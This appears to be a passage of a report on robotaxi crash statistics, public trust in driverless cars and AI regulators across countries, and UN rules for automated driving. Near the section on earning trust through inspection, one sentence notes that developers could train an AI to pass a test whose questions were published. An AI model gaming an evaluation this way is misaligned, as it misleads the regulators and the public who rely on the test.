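Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, but it has limited freedom to choose which crashes to count. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires operators to report every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury. Waymo lists the report number of each crash it counted, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was parked, because police data on human drivers leave those out too.

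The human crash rate is less certain than Waymo's. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. But even if we ignored four-fifths of the human drivers' serious crashes, the remaining rate would still be nearly four times Waymo's. The comparison doesn't cover motorways or snow.

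Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little from place to place (0.52 to 0.86 per million miles), while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 71% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco. Similarly, the same car could improve safety much more in a country with dangerous roads than in one with safe roads.

In China, the internet company Baidu has run fully driverless taxis since July 2022 under the name Apollo Go. The service had provided 20 million rides worldwide by February 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026), a total Waymo had reached two months earlier. Apollo Go's *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility* advertises 300 million kilometres of "safe autonomous driving", but only 190 million of those (118 million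 miles) were fully driverless, according to EVMagz's report on Baidu's earnings announcement.

Baidu says that its airbags deploy once every 12 million kilometres, or 0.13 times per million miles. This is worse than Waymo's 0.05 if Baidu counts only airbags in its own cars, but better than Waymo's 0.29 if it counts airbags in any vehicle involved. Baidu's figure comes from internal metrics, so outsiders can't check it against a list of crashes. They also can't tell whether the cars are safer than human drivers without a rate for human drivers on the same streets.

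In the United Arab Emirates, Uber and the Chinese company WeRide have run driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi since 2024. Baidu launched a commercial service in Dubai in April 2026 and plans to grow from 50 cars to more than 1,000, according to the research firm Sacra in *China Enables Baidu's Robotaxi Lead*. No crash rate seems to be public for either city, and a first-year figure for Dubai would mean little, even if it showed no serious crashes. If each of 50 cars drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 3.7 million miles in a year, and human drivers would have 0.8 serious crashes over that distance at the American rate.

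People in Dubai can't judge the safety of Baidu's robotaxis by their record in China alone. Baidu says in Gulf News' *How safe are driverless cars in Dubai?* that the cars have the same hardware in both places, but that it had to retrain the software on Dubai data because roundabouts there follow very different rules.

### How safe people say they would feel

The widest survey on driverless cars dates from 2021, when few people anywhere had access to a driverless car service. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories to imagine that such cars arrived in the next few years and say whether they would "feel safe being driven in a car without a human driver". Worldwide, 27% said they would and 65% that they would not.

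Denmark had the highest share of people who would feel safe in a self-driving car, at 45%, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan at 44%, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*. The share who would not feel safe was highest in the Philippines (88%), followed by Gabon (87%) and Indonesia, Zambia and Paraguay (86%). People in Afghanistan can't have been judging a local safety record, so these answers measure baseline trust.

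The ranking differs considerably from that of the 47-country survey, in which Danes trusted AI less than people in emerging economies did on average. Indonesians are among the most excited about AI products in Ipsos's polling, but among the least likely to say they would feel safe in a driverless car. This may be partly because Gallup also surveyed people without internet access. At every level of education, people with internet access were at least nine percentage points more likely than those without it to say they would feel safe.

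*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compared 29 countries using data collected between late 2022 and early 2026. Across those countries, 57% of adults were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. People in Japan were more comfortable than most, despite their low trust in AI in general.

Nationality is a poor guide to any one person's attitude. Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI's effect on jobs. *Cross-country differences in willingness to use conditionally automated driving systems* surveyed 7,896 people in eight countries and found statistically significant national differences. The two findings are compatible because even a small difference can be statistically significant in a sample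 that large.

Direct comparisons of China and the United States are scarce. An undated poll in London Loves Business' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* found that 63% of people in China supported fully autonomous vehicles, compared with 45% in Singapore, 32% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. Support in the United States was about half that in China, although the United States has the most detailed public safety record. Chinese robotaxis may be as safe as Waymo's, but the Chinese public has less evidence of their safety.

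The polling company YouGov asked 1,002 Americans about driverless taxis, and YouGov also polled 1,000 people in Britain.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust driverless taxis "not very much" or "not at all" | 74% | 79% |
| Would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances | 53% | 59% |
| Would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience | 78% | 85% |

People can think robotaxis are safe and still object to them because they put taxi drivers out of work. Britons were the most wary public in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy, and Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they feared job losses most. In the London Loves Business poll, however, safety was the main British concern.

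In May 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether an average person's car or a driverless car was safer for a pedestrian to meet at a crosswalk, which comes close to testing whether their trust is calibrated. Of the respondents, 61% chose the average person's car and 11% chose the driverless car. Waymo's cars have been in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have been in 93 over the same distance. Judged by Waymo's record, most respondents were wrong, though they may have had other companies' cars in mind.

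Waymo had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles by June 2026 without a crash that caused a serious injury. Human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes over that distance. Yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed by the University of Southern California that spring were sceptical of robotaxis' safety. Only 5% had recently used one.

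### Why passengers cannot learn the fatal-crash rate

Someone who takes two five-mile robotaxi rides every day travels 36,500 miles in ten years. If robotaxis caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for human drivers in 2013, this passenger would have a 99.96% chance of avoiding a fatal crash in that time. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, the chance would be 99.6%. Ten years of safe rides are almost equally likely in both cases, so the passenger can learn almost nothing from them about whether the cars are as safe as human drivers or ten times as dangerous.

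A whole fleet learns faster, but not fast. If deaths happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05,

upper bound on the death rate ≈ 3 / distance driven without a death.

To show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must therefore drive

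3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short even if nobody had died, and its comparison with human drivers doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. One death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to 435 million miles. The imaginary Dubai fleet of 50 cars would take 75 years to drive 275 million miles.

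Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so regulators can judge a fleet's injury record long before its record on deaths. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show that a fleet's rate was below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. To draw conclusions about deaths from injuries, regulators have to assume that whatever prevents the injuries also prevents the deaths. They also have to assume that the rate stays constant, although a major software update could change it suddenly.

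### What passengers rely on instead

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. They were 19 to 29 years old and had taken from one ride to more than 100. Some came to trust the cars because their own rides went well. One was fairly trusting from her first ride because she had heard of no accidents, and the cars' cautious driving reassured others.

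Several passengers also based their trust on the state. One reasoned that if the authorities allowed robotaxis on the market, the cars "must have reached a certain level of capability". Another felt reassured because companies had opened the service city by city, at first with safety operators on board in some areas. Such trust is well placed only if the authorities have checked the cars properly.

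Operators suspend service in extreme weather, which keeps the cars within the conditions they can handle, but passengers can misread this precaution. One passenger saw it as the companies giving up whenever driving became difficult. Passengers also judge a car by the information it gives them. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, found that the effect of a car's communication errors on trust depended on the driving situation.

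*From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) reports on 336 valid survey responses collected in Wuhan in October 2024 and March 2025, partly at robotaxi pick-up points. About 60% of respondents had ridden in a robotaxi. About 66% agreed that robotaxis were safe, and 77% said that seeing them in widespread use increased their trust.

But 77% thought that current laws and oversight were insufficient. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% considered the cars safe and the oversight inadequate. People can apparently trust the cars without being satisfied with the regulator. They may take a permit as assurance that a car meets some minimum standard but still want a higher one.

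Price makes it harder to infer trust from use. Apollo Go's subsidised fares in Wuhan were roughly a third of an ordinary taxi's, and only 36% of respondents said they would keep using robotaxis often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of traditional taxis. These answers are better evidence of the effect of price than the statistical model from which Cai and Wang conclude that sensitivity to cost was the strongest influence on people's choices. The estimate behind that conclusion has a t-statistic of 0.44, and about 2 is needed for significance.

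In the United States, too, people who have ridden in driverless cars are more comfortable with them. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" when asked how comfortable they would feel as passengers in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

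The rides may not have changed anyone's mind, because the same figures would arise if about 30% of people who were already comfortable with driverless cars and 3% of everyone else had taken a ride. That is quite plausible, since people who are afraid of driverless cars rarely order one. The same doubt applies to GWI's *Autonomous vehicles*, which reports that 30% of Californians were very or extremely comfortable with riding in a driverless car, compared with 17% of Americans overall. Californians see more robotaxis, but they may already have been keener on new technology.

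During 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while their willingness to consider using it grew, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. These opposite trends make it hard to tell whether trust is rising, although Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming to robotaxis.

### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, an outage in Wuhan stalled more than 100 Apollo Go cars, according to Sacra. In late April, China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive without human help within set areas and conditions, while cities reviewed safety controls.

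Baidu's airbag figure could have stayed the same that day, since a car can stop in the middle of the road without hitting anything. Using crash rates per mile also means treating each car as a separate risk. When 100 cars stop together, the cause is probably a failure in something they share, and a larger fleet would make the next failure worse. Some passengers Deng and He interviewed months earlier had worried about lost signals and network coverage. One had sat in a robotaxi for ten or twenty minutes while it and another robotaxi each waited for the other to move.

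No one seems to have asked people in Wuhan the same survey questions before and after the outage, so it is unclear how much trust fell. Cai and Wang had finished collecting their data a year earlier. The interviews suggest that trust would have fallen among people who relied on the absence of bad news. The suspension could have raised or lowered trust among people who relied on the state, because it showed that officials were willing to step in but also that they had licensed cars whose safety controls needed further review.

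The suspension had a clearer but limited effect on permits. It covered only new licences and did not apply abroad, and Baidu launched its commercial service in Dubai in the same month. Whether one country should act on another's incidents is a question for international vehicle rules.

### When robotaxis should expand

Regulators could let robotaxi fleets grow when the safety evidence is good enough, when the public trusts the cars, or only when both are true. They can go wrong by allowing a dangerous fleet or holding back a safe one.

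Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from delaying a safe robotaxi fleet and from admitting a dangerous one. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026. The total reached 271.3 million at the end of June, a pace of about 200 million miles a year. If human drivers covered that distance instead, they would have about 40 more crashes causing serious injury or death. Delaying an equally safe fleet of the same size by a year would therefore lead to about 40 extra serious crashes. Admitting a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would lead to about 42 extra ones over the same distance. Delay would do less harm if many of the passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus.

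Launching a dangerous fleet and delaying a safe one would do similar amounts of harm, so a regulator who cared only about the number of serious crashes would approve the fleet as soon as it was slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. Waiting to be 95% sure that it is safe means treating a crash caused by an early launch as about 18 times as bad as one that the launch would have prevented. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that such caution is harmful. He believes that autonomous vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives a year and that people resist them partly because they overrate their own driving. Saving that many lives would require driverless cars to replace a large share of human driving, not just taxis in a few cities.

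Regulators can let a robotaxi fleet expand in stages. After 50 million miles, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have had about 21 serious crashes instead of the 10 or 11 expected from human drivers, which would usually be enough to reveal the problem. Stopping the fleet then would limit the extra harm to about 10 serious crashes. Expanding in stages is much safer than approving a large fleet immediately, and it has fewer drawbacks than waiting for proof of the fleet's effect on deaths.

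The main weakness of relying on safety evidence is that regulators may measure the wrong thing. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, accept in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that driverless cars crash less, but object that a ride can go badly wrong for passengers or people on the street without a collision. The Wuhan outage is a good example. Regulators could meet much of this objection by also counting stalled cars, blocked roads and failed calls for help, but they would have to think of each kind of harm first.

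The argument for waiting for public trust is that pedestrians and other drivers, unlike passengers, don't choose to share the road with a robotaxi. In an earlier YouGov survey, 66% of Americans said they would feel unsafe walking in a city with driverless cars. On this view, people are entitled to a say in a risk that others impose on them, even if they overestimate it.

Trust is a poor test of when to expand, though. If regulators had required a majority to feel safe in a driverless car, none of the 121 countries and territories in the World Risk Poll would have qualified for service. Trust may also depend on people already having the service, as the answers in Wuhan suggest, so regulators who wait for it could wait forever. The same rule could let a poor system expand quickly wherever people are trusting.

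Requiring both safety evidence and trust prevents that second failure, and it may match what many people want. In a poll described by Ardary (2026, *Poll*), Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. But a fleet would have to wait for whichever condition took longer to meet. Only 11% of Americans think a driverless car is safer for a pedestrian to encounter than a human-driven one, so the wait could be long. If the cars were as safe as Waymo's, each year of waiting would lead to deaths they could have prevented.

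A better version would replace the opinion poll with conditions that a company can meet, such as publishing every crash and breakdown, accepting liability and stopping when a regulator orders it to. The number of cars allowed to run would then depend on safety evidence, and the public would have a say in the terms. People who never want to ride could refuse without preventing others from riding.

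Even under this rule, expansion would be slow in a new city that insisted on local evidence. With 50 cars, Dubai would need about four years without a serious crash to show that the cars were safer than human drivers who crash at the American rate. To reach 1,000 cars sooner, its regulator would have to rely on more frequent events, such as airbag deployments, or on the cars' record in China.

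## Who people trust to regulate AI

Robotaxi passengers who trust a car because the state has licensed it are trusting the regulator's judgement. Trust in regulators varies widely between countries. In 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. But people's answers also depend on party loyalty, general faith in institutions and opinions of foreign powers, so they are a poor guide to the quality of a country's oversight.

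### Pew's question about four regulators

In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country's government to regulate AI effectively. Each figure below is the median across the 25 countries, and "trust" means an answer of "a lot" or "some".

| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
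| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that trust in the EU to regulate AI varied widely even among its members. About seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted it, compared with about four in ten in Greece and Italy. Almost as many Americans trusted the EU (43%) as trusted their own country (44%). Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people trusted China.

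The 2026 survey that Lippert describes covered 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI. In the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked the question, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU.

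These results don't show that China has overtaken the EU since 2025, because none of the places where China led was in the earlier survey. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), by China's state broadcaster CGTN, cites 12 countries and regions for its headline. Pew added the same number between the two surveys, so Pew may have asked the question only in the new ones. In 2025, more people already trusted China than distrusted it in the middle-income countries of Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia.

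### Trust in one's own government and nervousness about AI

Ipsos asked people in 30 countries in 2025 whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did. Stanford HAI lists the United States last, at 31%, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). Singapore came first, at 81%, followed by Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%).

Pew's American figure was 13 points higher than Ipsos's, although both surveyed Americans in the same weeks. They recruited people differently, and one asked about regulating AI "responsibly" while the other asked about regulating it "effectively". A government could enforce its rules effectively for a bad purpose. The 13-point gap is larger than the one between the United States and France in Ipsos's ranking, so small differences between countries mean little unless they come from the same question.

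People who trust their government to regulate AI may still be nervous about it. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, reports that 58% of Singaporeans were anxious about AI, while 81% trusted the government to regulate it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39% were both anxious and trusting, or at least two thirds of the anxious group. In Indonesia, where trust in the government was almost as high, fewer than half were nervous.

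Within countries, however, people who worry about AI tend to trust regulators less. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Worry may lead people to doubt that anyone can control AI, or they may worry because they already doubt the regulator.

Countries with more trust in institutions generally also tend to have more trust in their AI regulator. On an index of trust in institutions by Edelman (2026), a public relations company, Indonesia scores 76, Singapore 65 and Canada 52. Across the twelve countries that score 50 or more and are also in Ipsos's survey, the two measures have a correlation of about 0.8. Much of what Ipsos measured may therefore have little to do with AI.

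### Legitimacy

Pew and Ipsos asked whether governments would regulate AI well. They did not ask about legitimacy, which is whether people accept a government's right to regulate AI even when they disagree with its decisions. A driver, for example, may think a speed limit is too low but accept the council's right to set it.

Surveys can measure accepted authority, which is a fact about people's attitudes, but they cannot establish whether authority is justified, meaning that it deserves acceptance. A government that controls the news and jails its critics may be widely accepted without deserving it, while a lawful and competent regulator may lack the acceptance it deserves.

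Philosophers disagree about what justifies authority. Some emphasise fair procedure, in which an elected parliament makes the rules, the regulator applies them equally and gives reasons, and people can appeal. Others emphasise good results, such as fewer injuries or fewer people wrongly refused a loan.

Most Canadians trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, though they can't vote in its elections. If companies followed EU rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, the rules might protect Canadians well. That would count in the EU's favour if regulators are judged by results, but Canadians would still have had no say in the rules.

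People may also think a government is capable but dislike how it uses its power. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) reports continuing concern about the Chinese government's respect for personal freedoms. Someone with that concern could sincerely tell a pollster that China regulates AI effectively but still not want to live under its rules.

### How trust in a regulator can be miscalibrated

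Trust in a regulator is calibrated if it rises when the regulator catches dangerous systems and falls when the regulator misses them. Few people can adjust their trust this way, since most respondents to the 47-country survey knew of no AI rules in their own country.

Pew's 2025 results show how much trust in the same regulator can differ between groups within one country.

| Country and regulator | More trusting group | Less trusting group |
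|---|---|---|
| United States, on the US | Republicans and leaners, 54% | Democrats and leaners, 36% |
| Germany, on the EU | Others, 78% | Supporters of the right-wing populist AfD, 43% |
| Australia, on the US | Political right, 53% | Political left, 15% |
| Poland, on the EU | Favourable view of the EU, 61% | Unfavourable view, 17% |
| Turkey, on the US | Favourable view of the US, 57% | Unfavourable view, 12% |
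| Turkey, on China | Favourable view of China, 55% | Unfavourable view, 21% |

In each row, both groups judged the same regulator at the same time, so its quality can't explain the gap. Some of the disagreement could still be reasonable, because people who want few rules may consider a government effective if it leaves companies alone, while people who want strict rules may consider it useless. But views of AI policy are unlikely to explain why, in many countries, trust depends on whether people support the governing coalition.

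Foreign policy can affect the answers in the same way. If 40% of Turks had a favourable view of the United States, then at the rates in the table, 30% of all Turks would trust it to regulate AI. If an unpopular war reduced the favourable share to 30%, that trust would fall to 25.5%, even if American rules on AI had not changed.

People's general opinions of the United States and China may have affected how much they trusted each country to regulate AI in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, just as Pew was starting its survey interviews. The Wire reports that, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Pew found that favourable views of the United States declined significantly in eight countries as the interviews continued. One of the eight was Sri Lanka, where people trusted China more than the United States to regulate AI. By the end of the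 survey, people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories, according to WRVO (2026). Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, told Euronews Next that China's improved image in middle-income countries probably contributed to its scores as a regulator.

People don't necessarily place the most trust in the country they think leads in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but China was not the most trusted.

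Fear can distort the answers too. In a country that punishes dissent, some people who distrust the government will tell an interviewer that they trust it. If 60% of people trust the government and half of the others hide their distrust, a poll will find 80% trust. Neither Pew's 2025 survey nor Ipsos's published ranking reports how much Chinese people trust their own government to regulate AI, so it is hard to say how China would compare with Singapore or India, and such a figure would be hard to interpret anyway.

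Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the added statement, but the researchers don't know which people.

### Two countries with opposite problems

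There are at least three answers to how public trust should affect oversight. Regulators could follow public attitudes, follow expert evidence of risk, or try to earn trust by letting people inspect and challenge their decisions. These answers differ most when public trust doesn't match the quality of oversight.

Suppose hospitals in two countries want to use the same AI to find cancer in scans. Doctors working alone miss 100 of every 1,000 cancers. The AI misses 50 on new scanners, but both countries use older scanners, on which it misses 150 until its developer fixes the problem. In country A, 80% of people trust the regulator, which reads the developer's paperwork and approves the AI. In country B, 30% trust the regulator, which tests the AI on local scans and insists on the fix. Patients who trust the regulator choose the AI, and the rest choose a doctor.

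| Cancers missed per 1,000 | Weak oversight | Strong oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of people trust the regulator | 140 (country A) | 60 |
| 30% of people trust the regulator | 115 | 85 (country B) |

Country A would be better off without the AI, while country B benefits from it despite its public's distrust. The effect of greater trust depends on the quality of oversight. Raising trust from 30% to 80% would prevent 25 missed cancers under strong oversight but cause 25 more under weak oversight. A government in country A's position should therefore improve its testing before trying to win more trust.

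### Following public attitudes

The best argument for following public attitudes is that the public bears the risks. An engineer can estimate how often an AI will fail, but has no special authority to decide how many failures other people should accept.

In country A, this approach leaves the problem in place because people are satisfied, so nobody demands better tests, and patients rarely find out that software missed a tumour. In country B, the regulator can't tell from this approach what to change. People might distrust the regulator because they want stricter rules, want fewer rules or dislike the party in power.

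American opinion is similarly hard to turn into policy. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67% of adults distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. At least 26% must have distrusted both, so moving power from one to the other would not satisfy them. In a separate 50-state survey, 41% expected federal regulation not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure.

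Many Europeans have no settled attitude toward AI for regulators to follow. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports on a nine-country survey in which 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. He says people generally want rules rather than bans. Regulators would still have to choose the rules.

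Public deliberation can help people form more considered views. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts, and the organisers surveyed them before and after. Most supported letting chatbots draw on past conversations, or behave in human-like ways, as long as users were told. In the Ipsos poll, which involved no deliberation, 79% also wanted companies to disclose their use of AI.

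The forum suggests that people in different countries can agree on specific conditions even if their general trust in AI differs. But Meta, which makes chatbots, helped choose the questions, none of which covered who should regulate chatbots. In country A, a citizens' panel could ask how the regulator had tested the cancer AI, which few patients would think to do. The panel would still need someone to measure how many cancers the AI missed on older scanners.

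### Following expert evidence

Experts can discover dangers that the public can't see. In country A, a proper test would reveal the fault on older scanners, and fixing it would cut missed cancers from 140 to 60. But a weak regulator produces little evidence, and officials may take the absence of bad news as a sign of safety. A rule that officials must follow the evidence works only if it also requires someone to collect it.

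In country B, the evidence supports keeping both the AI and the regulator. But because most patients refuse the AI, doctors miss 35 cancers that the AI would have found. Voters who distrust the regulator might also elect a government that abolishes it. Evidence of good results may justify the regulator's authority without persuading people to accept it.

Expert evidence is also different from expert opinion. Stanford HAI compares Pew's 2024 surveys of the American public and of 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Among the experts, 84% expected AI to improve medical care, compared with 44% of the public, and 73% expected it to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23%. The experts know more about AI, but many also earn their living from it. A regulator who adopted their opinions without testing them could end up with looser rules than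 the public would accept.

Even perfect evidence cannot settle every decision. A test can show that the repaired AI misses 50 cancers per 1,000, but not whether patients should have the right to refuse the AI or who should compensate those whose cancers it misses.

### Earning trust through inspection and challenge

A regulator can earn trust by publishing its tests, letting outsiders repeat them, and giving people a way to appeal that can change a decision. In country A, publishing the tests would reveal that the regulator had never tried the AI on older scanners. Trust would rightly fall, and if it fell to 30% before anyone fixed the AI, missed cancers would drop from 140 to 115.

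However, publication only helps if someone reads what is published, and people who already trust a regulator have little reason to check its work. Publication alone might therefore achieve nothing in country A. The law would also have to fund independent inspectors or require hospitals to report errors.

In country B, openness would let sceptical people find out that the regulator is good at its job, but it might not change many minds. Waymo's detailed crash record is public, but most Americans would still be uncomfortable in a driverless car. People who judge a regulator by the party in power may similarly ignore its test results. A successful appeal could be more persuasive than a published report, because it shows that the regulator can admit a mistake.

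This is the best of the three approaches, because it gives both publics a chance to correct their mistakes. It still needs experts to produce the evidence and the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator also can't safely publish everything, because developers could train an AI to pass a test whose questions they had seen, and attackers could exploit a published security flaw. Independent inspectors could examine such material in private, but then the public would have to trust the inspectors.

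*Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports on an online survey of adults in Singapore. Respondents trusted Singapore's government, universities and armed forces to oversee AI, but had little confidence in international organisations, the United States or China. An inspection by their own government might therefore reassure them more than one by a foreign body, even if the foreign body's tests were better.

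## International assurance for automated driving and multilingual AI

A regulator can save time and money by accepting another country's safety tests, as long as the tests would have given the same result at home. A car's brakes should work as well for a Japanese driver as for a German one, but the two drivers may react differently to the same warning. Governments have made two attempts at shared assurance (testing, auditing and certification meant to show that a system meets stated requirements). A UN body adopted the first global rules for automated driving in 2026, and a network of government institutes has jointly tested language models in ten languages. Both efforts have made more progress in assessing the systems than in assessing how people use them.

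### Two sets of UN rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which sets vehicle standards for the UN, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement, have largely the same technical requirements. Both cover systems that do all the driving within set conditions, including systems that sometimes ask a person to take over.

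As of early December 2026, neither set of rules is binding on manufacturers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July to object to No. 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The agreement has 60 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register, so at least 13 would have to object. The EU votes on behalf of its 27 member states and could block the regulation alone, but it helped to write the rules.

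The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law. A government that finds it can't do so has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text as binding law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. China has gone further with its own mandatory standard, which was awaiting approval in June. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that the standard strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse and excessive trust.

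### What manufacturers have to show

The central document is a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, describe the roads, weather and traffic the system can handle, and run a safety management system that auditors check. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them, record safety data and report serious events to the authorities.

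The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the global regulation states such requirements in words, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and sets no numerical limits. According to UN session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the safety case, management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

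This leaves room for disagreement about which human drivers to compare the system with. Human drivers have far more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, so an automated system could be safer than the average driver in one city but more dangerous than the average driver in the other. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for manufacturers to explain how they account for national differences, but doesn't recommend a particular method. Members are expected to vote on the guidance in March 2027.

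Monitoring is meant to catch hazards not covered by the safety case, but serious crashes are too rare to judge a small fleet's safety quickly. The European Commission has therefore presented research on earlier signs of danger, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. A following distance that signals danger in one country may be normal in another's denser traffic, so authorities might need to set the warning threshold locally.

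### Which approvals countries have to accept

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect on members | Binding on those that apply it | Each decides whether and how to adopt it |
| Approvals from other members | Must accept them | No duty to accept them |

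Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer asks one country's authority to approve a type of vehicle. If the authority approves it, every other country that applies the regulation must allow the type onto its market "without requiring any further testing" (United Nations, 2016). A country can keep its own rules but must accept the UN approval as an alternative to them. It can also choose not to apply the regulation.

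The 1998 agreement harmonises requirements but not approvals, so it can include both countries that approve vehicles before sale and countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a designated assessor may review the safety case under this agreement, depending on the country. Governments can also set stricter rules than the global ones.

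Under mutual recognition, countries that accept an approved vehicle rely on the competence of the authority that approved it. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for authorities' expertise also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles. The United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A country without specialists in automated driving can therefore accept the vehicles, but it may struggle to judge whether another country's specialists assessed them properly.

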